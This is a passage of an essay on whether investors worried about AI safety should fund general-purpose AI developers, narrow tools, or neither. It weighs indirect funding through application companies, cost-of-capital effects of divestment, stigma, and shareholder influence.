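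### The safety argument for narrow tools

Some people want investors to avoid general-purpose developers because of what those developers are building. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be a powerful tool. A program that predicts protein shapes, for example, is highly intelligent but narrow, and a person decides what to do with its answers. A system that combines all three at a high level could replace people in most work, and Aguirre doubts that anyone knows how to keep it under control.

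The essay proposes that governments limit the computing power companies may use to train and run models, and increase developers' liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties. An investor who declines to fund developers follows the same reasoning but cannot restrict them as a law can.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares critics' concern about the speed of AI development. In September 2026, he called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, the Associated Press reported. Two months later, investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares in its stock-market listing.

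Few venture investors seem to have adopted Aguirre's whole argument. Entrepreneur First, which funds and trains founders, comes close with a programme it started in 2024 for companies that build defences against threats such as cyberattacks and pandemics. Many more investors back specialised technology for commercial reasons. Fritjofsson and Sellers see investors moving into robotics, biotechnology and new kinds of chip because general-purpose developers would find these hard to copy. These investments could steer AI towards specialised tools without anyone intending it.

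Narrow tools can be dangerous too. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug discovery model, set to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, proposed 40,000 in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Fritjofsson and Sellers also list defence as an attractive field, and a narrow system there may be a weapon. Aguirre cares most about harm far outside a system's own field, which a narrow tool is mostly unable to cause.

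### Where an application company's money goes

An investor who avoids general-purpose AI developers may still fund them indirectly. If an application company spends 40% of its revenue on a developer's models, it pays that developer $40 million for every $100 million in sales.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in this company and still owns 5% of it when sales reach $100 million a year. The fund's share of the token bill is $2 million a year, so after five years it has sent the developer as much as a direct $10 million investment would have. But a developer has to spend part of its revenue on running the model, while it can spend all of an investment on training the next one. If running costs take up half the revenue, the fund's share takes ten years to provide $10 million that the developer can spend on training.

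The $40 million may also replace revenue the developer would have received anyway. If the same customers would otherwise have paid $50 million for the developer's own assistant, the application company has cost the developer $10 million in revenue. If they would otherwise have used no AI, the whole $40 million is new revenue.

Application companies can help developers by supplying training data, as well as by paying to use their models. Cursor's data helped train Grok 4.5, so an investor who backed Cursor as a narrow tool would have contributed to the kind of system Aguirre wants to prevent.

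Open-weight models reduce the payments to closed developers. If the company moves half of its work to an open-weight model that it runs itself, it pays the closed developer $20 million instead of $40 million. However, some of the savings go to cloud and chip companies, which invest in closed developers. Open weights also create a safety problem, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, and users can train away its safeguards.

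Tools that don't need a general model fit the argument best. A company built on a weather model such as Aurora pays nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic for that model. An investor who cares about this can ask a company how much it spends on general models and whether it lets any developer train on its data.

### Does withholding money change anything?

If one investor turns down a popular developer, another will usually take the place. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen examined a similar question for listed companies in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. When some investors refuse to hold certain shares, others have to hold more of them, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. That raises the companies' cost of capital, the return they must offer to attract money. A simplified version of the calculation is:

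rise in cost of capital ≈ P × s × (1 − ρ²) × a ÷ (1 − a)

P is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares in general, *s* is the avoided companies' share of the market, ρ is how closely their returns follow those of other shares, and *a* is the fraction of investors' money held by those who avoid these companies. The formula assumes that the avoided shares are about as volatile as the whole market.

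With P at 5%, *s* at 10% and ρ at 0.8, the results are:

| Share of money that stays away | Rise in cost of capital |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 90% | 1.62 percentage points |

In Peterson's main valuation case, a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the cost of capital would lower a developer's value by about 0.3%, too little to make any developer cancel a training run. AI shares tend to be more volatile than the market. If they were twice as volatile, the effect would be four times as large, but still small. Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that investors holding more than 80% of all wealth would have to decline to invest to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

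The calculation assumes a large market with many willing buyers, which a young company raising money usually lacks. In 2024, Menlo spent weeks worrying that it couldn't raise enough for Anthropic's $750 million round. A few refusals then might have left Anthropic with less money or a lower share price. By April 2026, would-be investors reportedly wanted far more shares than Anthropic was selling, so a refusal would have changed almost nothing. An investor who wants to slow general AI by withholding money therefore has the most influence over new laboratories that few others will fund.

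The same logic applies to narrow tools. A fund that wins a place in Harvey's next round probably only displaces another fund. But if a fund backs an unfashionable weather or laboratory tool that no one else will finance, the tool may exist only because of that investment.

Refusing to invest can also change what other people consider acceptable. In a 2013 study of the fossil fuel divestment campaign, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury at Oxford expected little direct effect on share prices. They thought stigma could do more damage, by making it harder for fossil fuel companies to hire and by encouraging stricter laws. AI developers depend heavily on a small number of researchers, so stigma could hurt them more than losing an investor would, but an investor creates stigma only by refusing publicly.

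### Should safety-minded investors own developers?

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors who want to change a company should buy its shares and use their votes. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later, he told Semafor that having a safety-focused company was good, but that funding one also meant proliferation.

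An early lead investor can negotiate for information and perhaps a board seat. An investor who put $15 million into Anthropic at its May 2026 price owns 0.0016% of it and has no realistic influence. Anthropic set up a trust to protect its mission instead of relying on shareholders. The trust's members hold no shares, and the trust has the power to choose some of the company's directors.

Investors who have influence over an AI developer may use it to protect their returns. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. The episode suggests that a developer's investors will resist a decision that threatens the business, though it wasn't a simple contest between safety and profit, because the board had never given a clear safety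 reason for the dismissal.

A stake in an AI developer can be useful even if it gives the investor no influence. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argues that a charity may do more good by owning the companies it worries about, because it then has the most money when they are growing and the problem is at its worst. Suppose a foundation that pays for AI safety research thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. Developers' shares would triple in value if progress is fast and halve if it is slow, while a broad portfolio would grow to 1.75 times its value either way. Both have the same expected value. But if each dollar of research does twice as much good when progress is fast, the research funded by the developers' shares would do about 24% more good on average.

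This works only if the foundation can sell its shares in time, which is easier now that Anthropic is listed, and stays willing to criticise companies it profits from. If a government slowed AI down, the foundation would lose money because of a policy it may have campaigned for, though by its own reasoning it would then need the money less.
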